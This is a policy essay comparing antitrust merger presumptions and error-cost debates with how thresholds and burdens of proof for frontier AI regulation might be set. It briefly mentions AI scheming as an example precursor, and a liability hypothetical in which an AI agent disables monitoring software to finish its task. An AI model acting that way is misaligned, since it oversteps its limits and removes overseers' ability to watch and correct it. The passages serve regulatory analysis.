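Accepting false alarms makes sense if they do little harm, but the argument is open to attack on this point. Carstensen and Lande believe that large mergers rarely make firms more efficient, and that firms forbidden to merge can often get the same savings by contract. Economists dispute the evidence on efficiency. Averitt himself treated N + 1 as a presumption, which enforcers should drop if keeping the extra firm would deny consumers a substantial saving.

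Lande and colleagues also argue that the law should act even earlier when the possible outcome is worse. They describe the two clauses of Section 7 as a sliding scale, on which a smaller step toward monopoly should trigger the law because monopoly is the worse harm. They favor this partly because wrongly allowing a merger can cause "enormous societal harms". This is the closest the antitrust literature comes to what many AI researchers want, which is a lower threshold of proof for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents.

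### Small steps that add up

A regulator can judge each step correctly and still end up with an outcome it never intended. Congress worried about this in 1950 with companies that grew through many small acquisitions.

In a market of ten firms with 10 percent each, the HHI is 1,000, and every merger between two of the original firms adds 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 points. Four such mergers raise the HHI to 1,800 without triggering the 2023 presumption, which requires a score above 1,800. The fifth raises it to 2,000 and triggers the presumption, even though it is identical to the first in size and effect. Its companies could fairly complain that they are being held responsible for their rivals' mergers.

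Carstensen and Lande would stop the sequence sooner. They admit that a trend is hard to recognise at its start, but suggest that enforcers should see it by the second or third similar merger, when this market's HHI would still be 1,400 or 1,600. They grant that a wave of mergers may have an innocent cause, such as a new technology that favours larger firms. An enforcer who acts that early will stop some harmless mergers.

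Applying this argument to AI is a fairly direct inference. If each new model raised a novice's chance of carrying out a certain cyberattack by three percentage points, a rule that blocked only releases adding more than five points to what existing models offer would allow every one of them. After ten releases, the novice's chance would have risen by 30 points. If the rule instead used a fixed baseline, such as what a novice could do without AI, it would block the second release.

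Merger law already has a fixed scale of this sort, because the HHI measures all the concentration in a market, whoever caused it. AI companies' own safety policies have been looser. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports proposals that companies define absolute risk above a given baseline, as one answer to the complaint that outsiders cannot verify the policies. A drawback of a fixed baseline is that it would hold the tenth developer responsible for a danger that nine others had mostly created, much like the fifth merger in the example.

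### Harm that nobody can undo

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for rules on frontier models. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper defined frontier models as those that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Anderljung and colleagues chose "could" deliberately, because many of their proposals have to apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They wrote that the models in use in 2023 did not yet appear to have such capabilities, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

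They gave three reasons for acting at that stage. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape detection. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it. And models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the original developer's safeguards.

Taken literally, "could" requires only a possibility of danger, which is a lower bar than the reasonable probability that courts require under Section 7. Anderljung and colleagues can defend this low bar because most of the requirements it triggers are mild. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, enforced by penalties or perhaps licences, and they warned against both overregulation and delay. California and New York have since enacted reporting duties, and the FRONTIER Act would add registration, but none of the three requires developers to get a licence before release.

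The argument for stronger measures rests mainly on irreversibility. Chief Justice Warren made a form of this argument in *Brown Shoe*, but firms can undo a merger, as Von's had to do with Shopping Bag after six years. *Synthetic futures and competition law* distinguishes strong irreversibility, where the cost of going back is insurmountable, from weak irreversibility, where it is modest. Most mergers lie somewhere between the two.

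The argument from irreversibility is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights or secures them poorly, because it cannot recall copies that have been published or stolen. The argument is weaker for a supervised release through the developer's own servers, which the developer can end quickly. Even then, an attack already carried out with the model may not be reversible.

A small example, again with invented numbers, shows the effect of irreversibility alone. A model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it today brings a benefit of 10. Testing it for a year first cuts the benefit to 6 but reveals for certain whether it is dangerous. If people discover the danger only after release, the loss is 300.

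| | Expected value if the loss is permanent (300) | Expected value if a recall limits the loss to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 − 0.02 × 300 = 4 | 10 − 0.02 × 30 = 9.4 |
| Test for a year first | 0.98 × 6 = 5.88 | 0.98 × 6 = 5.88 |

In both columns, the model is probably safe and releasing it at once has a positive expected value. Waiting is better only where nobody can undo the damage. This result assumes that the regulator learns something new from the year of testing. Otherwise, waiting would lose 4 in value and leave the danger unchanged.

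### Stopping one step before the line

A regulator that wants to act before a dangerous capability exists needs something earlier to measure. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model must have before it can acquire a dangerous one. Pistillo calls them "but for" skills, because the dangerous act is impossible without them, and suggests they could serve as "penultimate redlines".

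To break into a hospital's network and shut it down unaided, a model would first have to find a flaw in the network's software and write code that exploits it. (Pistillo's own example concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims of its own.) A model that cannot write such code cannot carry out the attack, so its developer needs no further proof that it is safe in this respect. If the model can write the code, it may still lack the other skills the attack requires.

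A rule based on precursors reduces false negatives but produces more false positives. Suppose that 20 of 100 models can write the attack code, and four of those can complete an attack. A rule triggered by the ability to write the code catches all four dangerous models and 16 others. A rule triggered by the ability to complete an attack catches only the four, if the test is perfect, but gives no warning before a model becomes dangerous. Like N + 1, the precursor rule sets the legal line one step before the point where people expect harm to begin.

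The response a threshold triggers matters as much as where the threshold is set. Under Pistillo's proposal, a company would commit in advance to protective measures for each precursor, and would pause development or release only if it could not show with evidence that the system was safe. For most of the 16 harmless models, a false alarm would mean extra safeguards rather than a ban.

Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on a common list of precursors, which company policies and later laws could adopt by reference. That would fix a weakness in California's SB 53, under which the state enforces whatever thresholds a company sets for itself. The practical objections are that experts may never agree on which skills lead to disaster, capabilities change quickly, and an international standard usually takes about three years. Pistillo answers that companies can work through an industry body,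 starting with the skills they do agree on, and leave the formal standard for later.

That reply addresses delay but not the harder problem that a precursor gives warning only if it arrives well before the capability it leads to. Anderljung et al. worry that capabilities arise unexpectedly. If one training run produced both the code-writing skill and the complete attack, the model would cross both lines at once. Anderljung et al. also recommend that developers avoid large jumps in capability between model generations. Smaller jumps would make precursors more likely to appear in time to be useful.

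### What carries over from redundancy

N + 1 resembles an AI safety margin, but only part of the argument for it applies to AI. Carstensen and Lande write only about markets, so the comparison below is an inference.

| Step in the merger argument | Counterpart for AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows exactly how many firms a market needs | Nobody knows which level of capability makes a catastrophe feasible | Yes, and more strongly |
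| A firm may fail unexpectedly | A safeguard may fail unexpectedly | Yes, if safeguards do not fail together |
| A remedy may not work | A repair after release may not work | Yes, especially once weights are public |
| The extra firm costs little | Holding a model back costs little | Not without separate evidence |
| The margin consists of one more competitor | The margin consists of more safeguards or an earlier trigger | No; more competitors may mean more racing |

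Uncertainty is greater for AI than for mergers because antitrust enforcers can study how prices changed after thousands of past mergers, while no comparable record exists of catastrophes caused by AI models. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that they did not know where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities.

The calculation about failing firms also applies to safeguards, with the same caution. Two filters that each miss 10 percent of harmful requests would together miss 1 percent if their errors were independent. If the same requests get past both, the filters together still miss 10 percent, and the second adds nothing. A developer that claims a safety margin should therefore have to show that its safeguards fail for different reasons.

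The analogy fails on the claim about cost. Carstensen and Lande support that claim with studies of whether merged firms became more efficient, and those studies do not show what would be lost by delaying a model that might speed up medical research. Someone who wants a similar margin for AI has to argue from the size of the possible harm instead.

### Precaution turned against itself

This position is a form of the precautionary principle. In *Synthetic futures and competition law*, Ioannis Lianos distinguishes three conditions for making decisions. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their odds. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but cannot estimate the odds, and under ignorance they do not know all the outcomes either. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suits decisions under risk, but in complex systems it tends to underestimate unlikely but very damaging events.

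Lianos suggests that when authorities cannot estimate the probability of harm, they may give evidence of serious and irreversible harm more weight than reassuring evidence, which means preferring false positives to false negatives. They may also adopt "precautionary defaults", such as a presumption that applies until better information arrives. These proposals concern market power and may not suit dangerous AI capabilities, though the probability of harm is at least as uncertain there.

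Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, criticizes the strong form of the principle, which places the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein argues that this version "leads in no direction at all" because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Applied consistently, the principle would therefore forbid both an activity and the rule against it.

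A regulator might hold back an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws because criminals could use it. But software makers could have used the same model to find and repair those flaws. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that automated flaw-finding might eventually help defenders more than attackers. If so, holding the model back could leave a hospital's network easier to break into, and the precautionary principle would count against the regulator's order as much as against the release. Merger law has the same problem on a smaller scale, since blocking a merger can leave two weak firms where one strong firm might have survived.

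Defenders of precaution usually reply by limiting it to catastrophic or irreversible harms. Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to this narrower principle when only one of the options could cause such a harm. For example, the principle favors delaying a chatbot that writes better advertisements but can also help a novice make a pathogen, because delay risks some lost profit while release risks a great many lives.

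The principle also needs a minimum standard of evidence, or any imaginable disaster would be enough to justify action. Lianos cites a requirement of "sufficient" and credible scientific evidence that a threat exists, and the philosopher Daniel Steel's condition that the response be proportional to how plausible and severe the threat is. Under these conditions, the principle supports safeguards against a plausible danger and a ban on a grave one, but neither when the danger is only a guess.

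The hard cases are those where either releasing or restricting a model could lead to catastrophe. A model that could help design a pathogen might also help design the vaccine, and a model that finds flaws in power grids might be the best way to repair them. Neither the narrower principle nor the strong one resolves these cases. A regulator could look for a middle course, such as giving grid operators the model some months before anyone else, but to choose one it would have to compare how severe and how likely each danger is, using the same poor evidence that made precaution attractive.

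## The case for waiting until harm is shown to be likely

Poor evidence can also be a reason not to intervene. Critics of over-enforcement argue that a regulator who cannot predict harm reliably will often block harmless activity, and that few people will notice because the lost benefits never appear. This argument gained ground in antitrust during the 1970s and 1980s, and it explains much of the demand for stronger proof. In AI policy, it supports letting developers release their models while preparing society for misuse and making developers pay for harm afterwards.

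### Bork's demand for a theory of harm

Robert Bork, a Yale law professor and later a federal judge, set out the critique in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis* (Baker 2015) calls the book arguably the most influential statement of the Chicago School, whose members judged antitrust rules by their effect on consumers. Bork wanted the law to apply only to agreements to fix prices or divide markets, mergers that left one or two firms, and a few ways of driving out rivals. The Philadelphia bank merger would easily have been legal under his rules, since it left 41 banks.

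Bork objected that the Supreme Court had blocked mergers without a convincing account of how they would hurt customers. In *Brown Shoe*, for example, Warren feared that Brown would push its shoes into Kinney's shops. Chicago scholars doubted that a firm could gain much this way. Barnett retells their argument using a monopoly maker of shoe machinery that forces its customers to buy its leather as well. Suppose a shoemaker will pay at most $100 for the machinery and leather together, and leather costs $30 elsewhere. The monopolist can already charge $70 for the machinery. If it charges $50 for leather, it must cut the machinery's price to $50. It gains nothing, so it probably has another reason for selling the two together, such as quality control.

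Barnett accepts that there are exceptions. A firm can bundle products to shut out equally efficient rivals, who would then have to enter two markets at once. A federal appeals court accepted a theory of this kind in 2001, after Microsoft had built its web browser into Windows and restricted how Netscape could distribute a competing one. Bork's demand therefore allows early action if the enforcer can explain how customers would be harmed. By inference, an AI regulator could not rely on a count of training operations alone and would have to trace the steps from, for example, a model's skill at finding software flaws to a damaged hospital network.

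### Easterbrook's asymmetry

Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave the critique its most general form in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). The argument runs as follows:

1. Judges make mistakes in both directions, especially about unfamiliar business practices whose purpose nobody yet understands.
2. If a judge wrongly allows a harmful practice, the firm earns monopoly profits. Those profits attract competitors, who push prices back down, so the damage shrinks.
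3. If a judge wrongly bans a useful practice, competition cannot repair the mistake. Other firms must follow the precedent too, and everyone loses the benefit until a court changes its mind.
4. Judges should therefore lean toward false negatives, and plaintiffs should have to pass some simple tests, such as showing that the firm has market power, before a full trial.

Easterbrook claimed only that the incentive to enter a monopolised market limits the cost of false negatives more than anything limits the cost of false positives, as Wright and Mungan (2021) point out in *The Easterbrook Theorem*. He did not claim that markets correct themselves perfectly.

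Whether wrongly permitting a practice does more damage than wrongly banning one can depend on how quickly new competitors enter. In a hypothetical case, a wrongly permitted practice costs customers $100 million in its first year, and new competitors cut that loss by 30 percent a year, for a total of about $333 million (100 ÷ 0.3). A wrongly banned practice that would have saved customers $40 million a year costs them $800 million if the precedent lasts 20 years, so the ban does more damage even though its yearly cost starts lower. But if competitors cut the loss by only 10 percent a year, the permitted practice costs $1 billion and is the worse mistake.

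Wright and Mungan treat the standard of proof as a way to minimise the cost of both errors. In the simplest version of that idea, a false positive costs *F*, a false negative costs *N*, and the probability of harm is *p*. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *N* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *N*)

With the first set of figures, the judge should act only if harm is at least 71 percent likely. If wrongly allowing something is as harmful as wrongly blocking it, the threshold is 50 percent, and if it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1 percent. So Easterbrook's reasoning favours waiting only where wrongly allowing something is the less harmful mistake. Baker denies that it generally is, even in antitrust, where a monopoly's profits attract rivals. The claim is much harder to maintain for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because market forces would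 not reverse an epidemic.

### What a 30 percent share predicts

*Philadelphia National Bank* seems to fit Easterbrook's worry about mistakes that last. In *Philadelphia National Bank: Bad Economics, Bad Law, Good Riddance* (2015), federal appeals judge Douglas Ginsburg and Federal Trade Commission member Joshua Wright attack the presumption that Brennan created in the case. They accept that the Court's decision was well supported by the standards of 1963, when economists followed the work of Joe Bain, who had found that firms in concentrated markets tended to earn higher profits.

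That research later lost its authority. Harold Demsetz and others argued that some markets are concentrated because their largest firms are more efficient, which would also explain the higher profits. Concentration in those markets would then be a result of competition. Ginsburg and Wright concluded that no general economic model justifies shifting the burden to the companies at any particular market share.

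In *Antitrust Academy*, a column in the newsletter Competition on the Merits, Wright argues that to justify the presumption, economists would have to show that a merger producing a market share above 30 percent is more likely than not to create market power at consumers' expense. Wright knows of no such evidence. Yet the presumption usually decides the case. Ginsburg and Wright counted 106 cases in which the government invoked it, and the companies overcame it in only 17, or 16 percent.

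Wright also explains why the rule has survived. A company that wanted the Supreme Court to reconsider it would have to keep its deal in place for at least four years, and most give up after their first loss. The rule also spread early. In *Continental Can* (1964), the Court blocked a merger between a maker of metal cans and a maker of glass containers that would have held 25 percent of their combined market, partly because that share approached the level in the Philadelphia case.

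The objection to the economics is strong, but Wright's test may ask for too much. It assumes that the government must show that harm is more likely than not, whereas Lande and colleagues read "may be" as covering less likely harms. Evidence that 35 percent of such mergers hurt consumers would fail Wright's test but might satisfy theirs. The count of 17 in 106 doesn't settle the matter, since enforcers probably invoke the presumption in their strongest cases. Replying to an earlier speech by Wright, Baker and Salop (2013) argued in *Should the Philadelphia National Bank Presumption Be Abandoned or Allowed to Evolve?* that courts should keep updating the presumption.

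Wright's question could also be asked about a law that banned every model above a compute threshold, because the law's defenders would need evidence about how often such models cause catastrophes.

### "PreCrime" in AI markets

Barnett applies the critique to competition among AI companies and compares regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. American, British and European authorities began investigating partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers before they had identified any significant harm to competition. In its lawsuit over Google's search engine, the Justice Department sought to make Google report every investment in an AI company, including those too small to require the usual merger notice.

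The regulators mainly suspected that Microsoft would use its investment of about $13 billion in OpenAI to dominate AI as well as office software. Barnett responds that OpenAI at first had to buy its cloud computing from Microsoft, but by January 2025 Microsoft had only a right of first refusal, which it gave up in October. OpenAI meanwhile licensed its chatbot to Apple and bought computing power from Microsoft's competitors. Barnett argues that an independent developer might never have entered the market without a rich partner, so blocking such deals could leave the field to the technology giants.

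This evidence is more persuasive than the comparison with the film, since Congress wrote "may be" into Section 7 so that judges could act before harm. The evidence also has limits. Barnett reports that ChatGPT had about 75 percent of American chatbot use in December 2025, with Microsoft, Perplexity and Google far behind. Those shares give an HHI of about 5,800, more than three times the level at which the merger presumption begins. Barnett answers that digital leaders often fall suddenly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared. Barnett calls the analysis tentative because the market is so young, and none of the evidence bears on whether a model is dangerous.

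### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against early restriction where the danger comes from misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they reject nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences or bans on publishing model weights. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

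Their objection is partly political. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they consider estimates of catastrophic AI risk too poorly grounded to settle the disagreement. Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), allows some precaution but calls for stronger justification when a rule restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, particularly if it burdens the makers of a tool instead of the criminals who misuse it, or if a less restrictive remedy exists.

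Lande and colleagues would require less proof as the possible harm grows, while Kapoor and Narayanan would require more as the restriction grows. The two principles are compatible, but they have opposite effects on the proof required when a regulator wants to ban a model that might cause a catastrophe.

The objection is also practical. Inspectors can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and openly available models trail the most advanced ones by months. A restriction would delay the spread of advanced AI by only a few months unless the government kept adding to it, for instance by approving every release. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, a society that had relied on restriction would have few other defences.

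Kapoor and Narayanan take their main example of resilience from computer security. For years, anyone could download programs that find software flaws far faster than a person can. Criminals could use them, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. A government could help hospitals defend themselves by paying for AI-assisted tests of their networks and for repairs. It could guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

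They do not expect building resilience to go smoothly. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and the federal government is not good at the patient work required. They also concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. A hospital that needs six months to repair its software would benefit from a six-month delay, so restriction and resilience may work better together than either alone. A delay of a few months would achieve less against a danger that takes years to defend against.

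Narayanan and Kapoor's position is also compatible with much of the existing law. They favour transparency requirements, incident reports and whistleblower protection, all of which appear in California's SB 53, but they oppose powers to stop a release. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Evidence of those harms already exists, so there is no need to wait for it.

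The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. That claim matters most for jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker need not wait for companies to reorganise around AI, so the case for resilience depends more on whether defenders can keep up than on slow adoption.

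### Who benefits from early rules

Early rules may also protect the large developers they are meant to control, because much of the cost of complying is the same for a small firm as for a large one. A $10 million audit programme would take 2 percent of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million a year, but only 0.1 percent for one that earns $10 billion. Opponents of California's SB 1047 made this complaint on behalf of start-ups and developers who publish their models' weights.

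The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 is a precedent. The largest American meatpackers first opposed federal inspection, then supported it after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* damaged public trust in their products. They secured an agreement that taxpayers would pay for the inspectors, while smaller packers struggled more with the other costs of compliance. The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by reserving its heaviest duties for the companies with the most revenue and AI spending. This protects small developers, but one that built a dangerous model would face lighter supervision.

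Arguments about entrenchment often mix the claim that a safety rule would reduce competition with the claim that concentration would itself make AI more dangerous. The first identifies a drawback of the rule but is not evidence that the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor make both claims. They fear that a few companies controlling powerful AI would create single points of failure and concentrate political power. But they admit that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, even as it worsened the risks they take more seriously. A merger judge can treat the loss of a competitor as a harm, but an AI regulator would first have to decide whether the risks from concentration matter more than those from superintelligence.

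### Boilers and red flags

Legislators have often waited for visible disasters. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 passengers dead or missing. Congress passed a safety law that July. It required inspections but did not define a safe boiler, and local judges chose the inspectors, some of whom had doubtful qualifications. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* was wrecked on the Hudson while racing another boat, with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats aboard. At least 70 people died. Congress passed a much more detailed law 33 days later, requiring pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers.

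Enforcement remained weak. The *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded in 1865 and probably killed more than 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service with uniform standards in 1871, 33 years after its first attempt.

Waiting taught Congress by 1852 that steamboat boilers should be tested under pressure. But Congress learned slowly, while many people died, and wrote its laws in a hurry after public outrage. Steamboat accidents were frequent and limited enough for legislators to learn from them, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI might not give them repeated chances to learn.

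Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the standard warning against strict early rules. It required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle and limited the vehicle to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament had in mind steam engines weighing 12 tons or more, but the rule later applied equally to motor cars of about one ton, and Parliament did not repeal it until 1896. This looks like Easterbrook's lasting false positive, though members of Parliament had already heard of fatal accidents when they voted for a rule that could not adapt to changes in vehicles.

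A 2026 legal comparison of SB 1047 with these laws argues that developers should demonstrate safety before harm occurs, supervised by a central body with technical expertise, and does not treat the laws as a case for waiting. But it also warns that a rule imposed too early and too strictly can do more damage than the technology. It argues that SB 1047 repeated the steamboat law's mistake of leaving crucial details for later.

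### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability can discipline developers without requiring anyone to predict which models are dangerous. Developers release what they choose and compensate victims if their models cause harm. Courts examine harm that has already happened, and developers, who know their models best, decide how much care to take. Narayanan and Kapoor think this suits AI better than assessing risks in advance. However, victims may struggle to prove what caused their injury, and the fear of lawsuits may deter useful work.

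The most serious reply is that a developer could not pay the damages from a large enough disaster. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million. The company can lose no more than it owns, and would pay nothing if the disaster destroyed the courts, so its expected liability is at most $2 million. It has no financial reason to spend $50 million on safeguards that would remove the danger, even though they would prevent $100 million in expected harm.

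In a 2024 article on tort law, the body of law under which injured people sue, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts charge developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's network disables the monitoring software to finish its task and causes $20 million in damage. The loss is modest because the agent controlled only one network, but a more capable agent with the same fault might cause a disaster. The court would award ordinary compensation and add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to cover the uninsurable risk of such a disaster.

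In the earlier example, the company's own liability leaves $98 million of expected harm uncovered. If the model has a 10 percent chance of causing the smaller accident, punitive damages of $980 million for that accident would cover the rest, because 0.1 × 980 = 98. The company would then have a reason to fix the fault before release. This works only if the precautions that prevent the small accident also prevent the large one. Otherwise, a developer could fix the minor faults and leave the dangerous one in place.

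There are two legal obstacles. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in this example is 49 times the compensation.

The method also fails when the danger is greatest. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, the uncovered harm would be $9.8 billion and the punitive award would have to be $98 billion, almost five times what the company is worth. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities.

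Both parts of the proposal act on risk as well as harm. The punitive damages are for a catastrophe that has not happened, and to calculate them a jury would have to rely on the same uncertain probability estimates that critics of early regulation distrust. The insurance requirement applies before any accident. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover its model would have to withhold it, even if no official had found it dangerous.

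## The case for presumptions that a developer can rebut

Weil's insurance requirement would leave each developer to convince an insurer that its model is tolerably safe. A regulator could instead require developers to convince it directly. Under this middle position, a measurable fact, such as a high score on a hacking test, creates a presumption that a model is dangerous. The developer, who knows the model best, then has to rebut that presumption, and stronger evidence of danger requires a stronger rebuttal. The idea comes from merger law's structural presumption, though its defenders in antitrust write only about markets.

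### How strong an answer has to be

*The Evolution and Vitality of Merger Presumptions* (Salop 2015) treats a presumption as an estimate that a judge makes before looking at the particular merger. The companies' rebuttal is new evidence, which may be misleading. Suppose 80 of every 100 mergers of a certain kind harm customers, and the evidence at trial points the wrong way a quarter of the time. Then 20 of the 80 harmful mergers will look beneficial, along with 15 of the 20 beneficial ones. Of the 35 that look beneficial, 57 percent are harmful, so a judge who allowed them all would be wrong more often than not.

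More accurate evidence can be good enough to rebut the presumption. If 80 of 100 mergers are harmful and the evidence is wrong only 10 percent of the time, 26 mergers look beneficial and 18 of those (69 percent) are. Less accurate evidence can also be good enough if the presumption is weaker. If only 60 of the 100 mergers are harmful and the evidence is wrong a quarter of the time, 45 look beneficial and 30 of those are. Under Salop's assumptions, rebuttal evidence should overcome the presumption when it is wrong less often than the presumption is.

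That rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally damaging. Salop (2017) adds in *An Enquiry Meet for the Case* that a presumption of harm should be harder to rebut when false negatives do more damage. The last column of the table covers a case where a false negative does four times as much damage as a false positive, so a judge should act whenever the chance of harm exceeds 20 percent.

| Harmful cases in the category | Highest error rate for a successful rebuttal, equal costs | Highest error rate if a false negative costs four times as much |
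|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 40 percent | 14 percent |
| 80 percent | 20 percent | 6 percent |
| 95 percent | 5 percent | 1.3 percent |

Judges have no such figures, but they ask merging companies for more evidence when concentration is higher. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped a merger between the second and third largest American makers of baby food, which would have left only two. The companies argued that the two survivors would find it hard to collude. The court wanted proof that collusion would be harder in baby food than in other industries. Enforcers also seem to use a sliding scale. Malcolm Coate's study of Federal Trade Commission merger investigations from 1993 to 2010, which Salop cites, found that the Commission challenged 32 percent of the mergers with a combined share below 45 percent, 63 percent of those between 45 and 60 percent, and more than 75 percent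 of those above 60 percent.

The case for a rebuttable presumption depends on the presumption being roughly accurate. *Horizontal Mergers, Market Structure, and Burdens of Proof* (Hovenkamp and Shapiro 2018) defends the presumption against mergers that greatly increase concentration, citing studies of prices within the same industry and reviews of completed mergers. It accepts the Chicago School's point that some firms grow large because they are efficient, but argues that this supports the presumption. If the leading firms are hard to match, smaller rivals cannot replace the competition lost when two leaders merge. There is no comparable evidence linking AI models' test scores to harm, so any percentage put on a model's danger would be much closer to a guess.

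### Who holds the evidence

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill company sold a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, recounts that the liquid contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze and that more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Massengill could have tested the drug for toxicity before selling it, while the government had no chance to do so.

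Salop argues that one reason to make defendants rebut a presumption is that they have better access to the evidence. He adds that a presumption discourages weak cases, because companies would go to trial only if they expected their evidence to hold up. Hovenkamp and Shapiro point out that the size and form of a merger's harm are usually uncertain before it happens, which limits what the government can prove. They therefore think the outcome often depends on who carries the burden of proof.

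The argument seems at least as strong for AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) observe in *An FDA for AI?* that developers hesitate to share information about their models and may never write down some of their own tests. If a regulator must prove danger on its own, a developer benefits from not looking for it. A presumption reverses that incentive, because a developer without evidence cannot rebut it.

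Antitrust scholars disagree about how heavy the burden of rebuttal should be. In *Baker Hughes*, Thomas objected to placing a heavy burden on companies when the government's opening case is easy to make. Hovenkamp and Shapiro find this puzzling, since a stronger government case should be harder to answer. Salop is more sympathetic to Thomas, because economists now consider concentration a weaker predictor of harm than they did in 1963.

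Separating how easy evidence is to establish from how strong it is resolves part of the disagreement. A good hacking evaluation takes more work than a compute count, which is easy to establish but weak evidence. Because the evaluation is much stronger evidence, a developer should have to do more to rebut it.

A legislature could also require the companies to persuade the judge, not just produce evidence. A 2017 Senate bill led by Amy Klobuchar would have required merging companies to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that their deal was harmless. Hovenkamp and Shapiro suggested that a bill could go further and require clear and convincing evidence.

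### Approval before release

Approval regulation puts the heaviest burden on the developer. The regulator requires tests and can refuse to approve a product for sale based on the results. Europe's presumption at 10^25 operations leads only to extra duties, whereas an approval rule would keep the model off the market until its developer had satisfied the regulator.

*Certified Safe* adapts the process by which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs:

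1. A developer that plans to exceed a large compute threshold applies for permission to train. It estimates how the model's capabilities will progress and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans experiments to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks them. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with the conditions of release.

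*Certified Safe* acknowledges that a company might use a model internally without permission, that the threshold may catch safe models, and that reliable experiments for each requirement do not yet exist.

Carpenter, who has written a history of American drug regulation, and Ezell doubt that the drug model fits AI well. A drug is a molecule that regulators can identify, whereas a model's abilities change when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. Drug regulators also know to look for harms such as liver damage, and they have decades of data on it and trials large enough to estimate how often it occurs. With AI, nobody may be able to assign a probability to the worst harms, or even imagine all of them. Similarly, the stress tests that officials ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

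Thieves can copy an AI model before its release, whereas a failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf. Even drug companies often fall behind on the tests they owe. Of their 85 commitments to do further studies on drugs approved in 2008, they had fulfilled only 26 five years later.

Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests and experience with lighter rules could overcome these obstacles. Federal drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. They concede that regulators may not be able to learn this slowly with AI, since the worst harms could come first and be hard to recover from.

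A rebuttable presumption about one named danger avoids some of these difficulties. If the danger is hacking, for instance, the regulator needs a good test for it but not a list of everything that could go wrong. The regulator still has to decide when a modified model needs a new assessment.

### Building capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They reject a purely hands-off policy because AI with major military uses will need some oversight. They also reject licensing that requires proof of safety, since governments have a poor record of predicting technology. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 American law on home audio recording mostly obsolete almost at once.

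Winter and Bullock would start with reporting duties, outside audits, whistleblower protection and government testing of models. These measures place little burden on developers. For example, an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They think that building expertise takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will act too late or clumsily.

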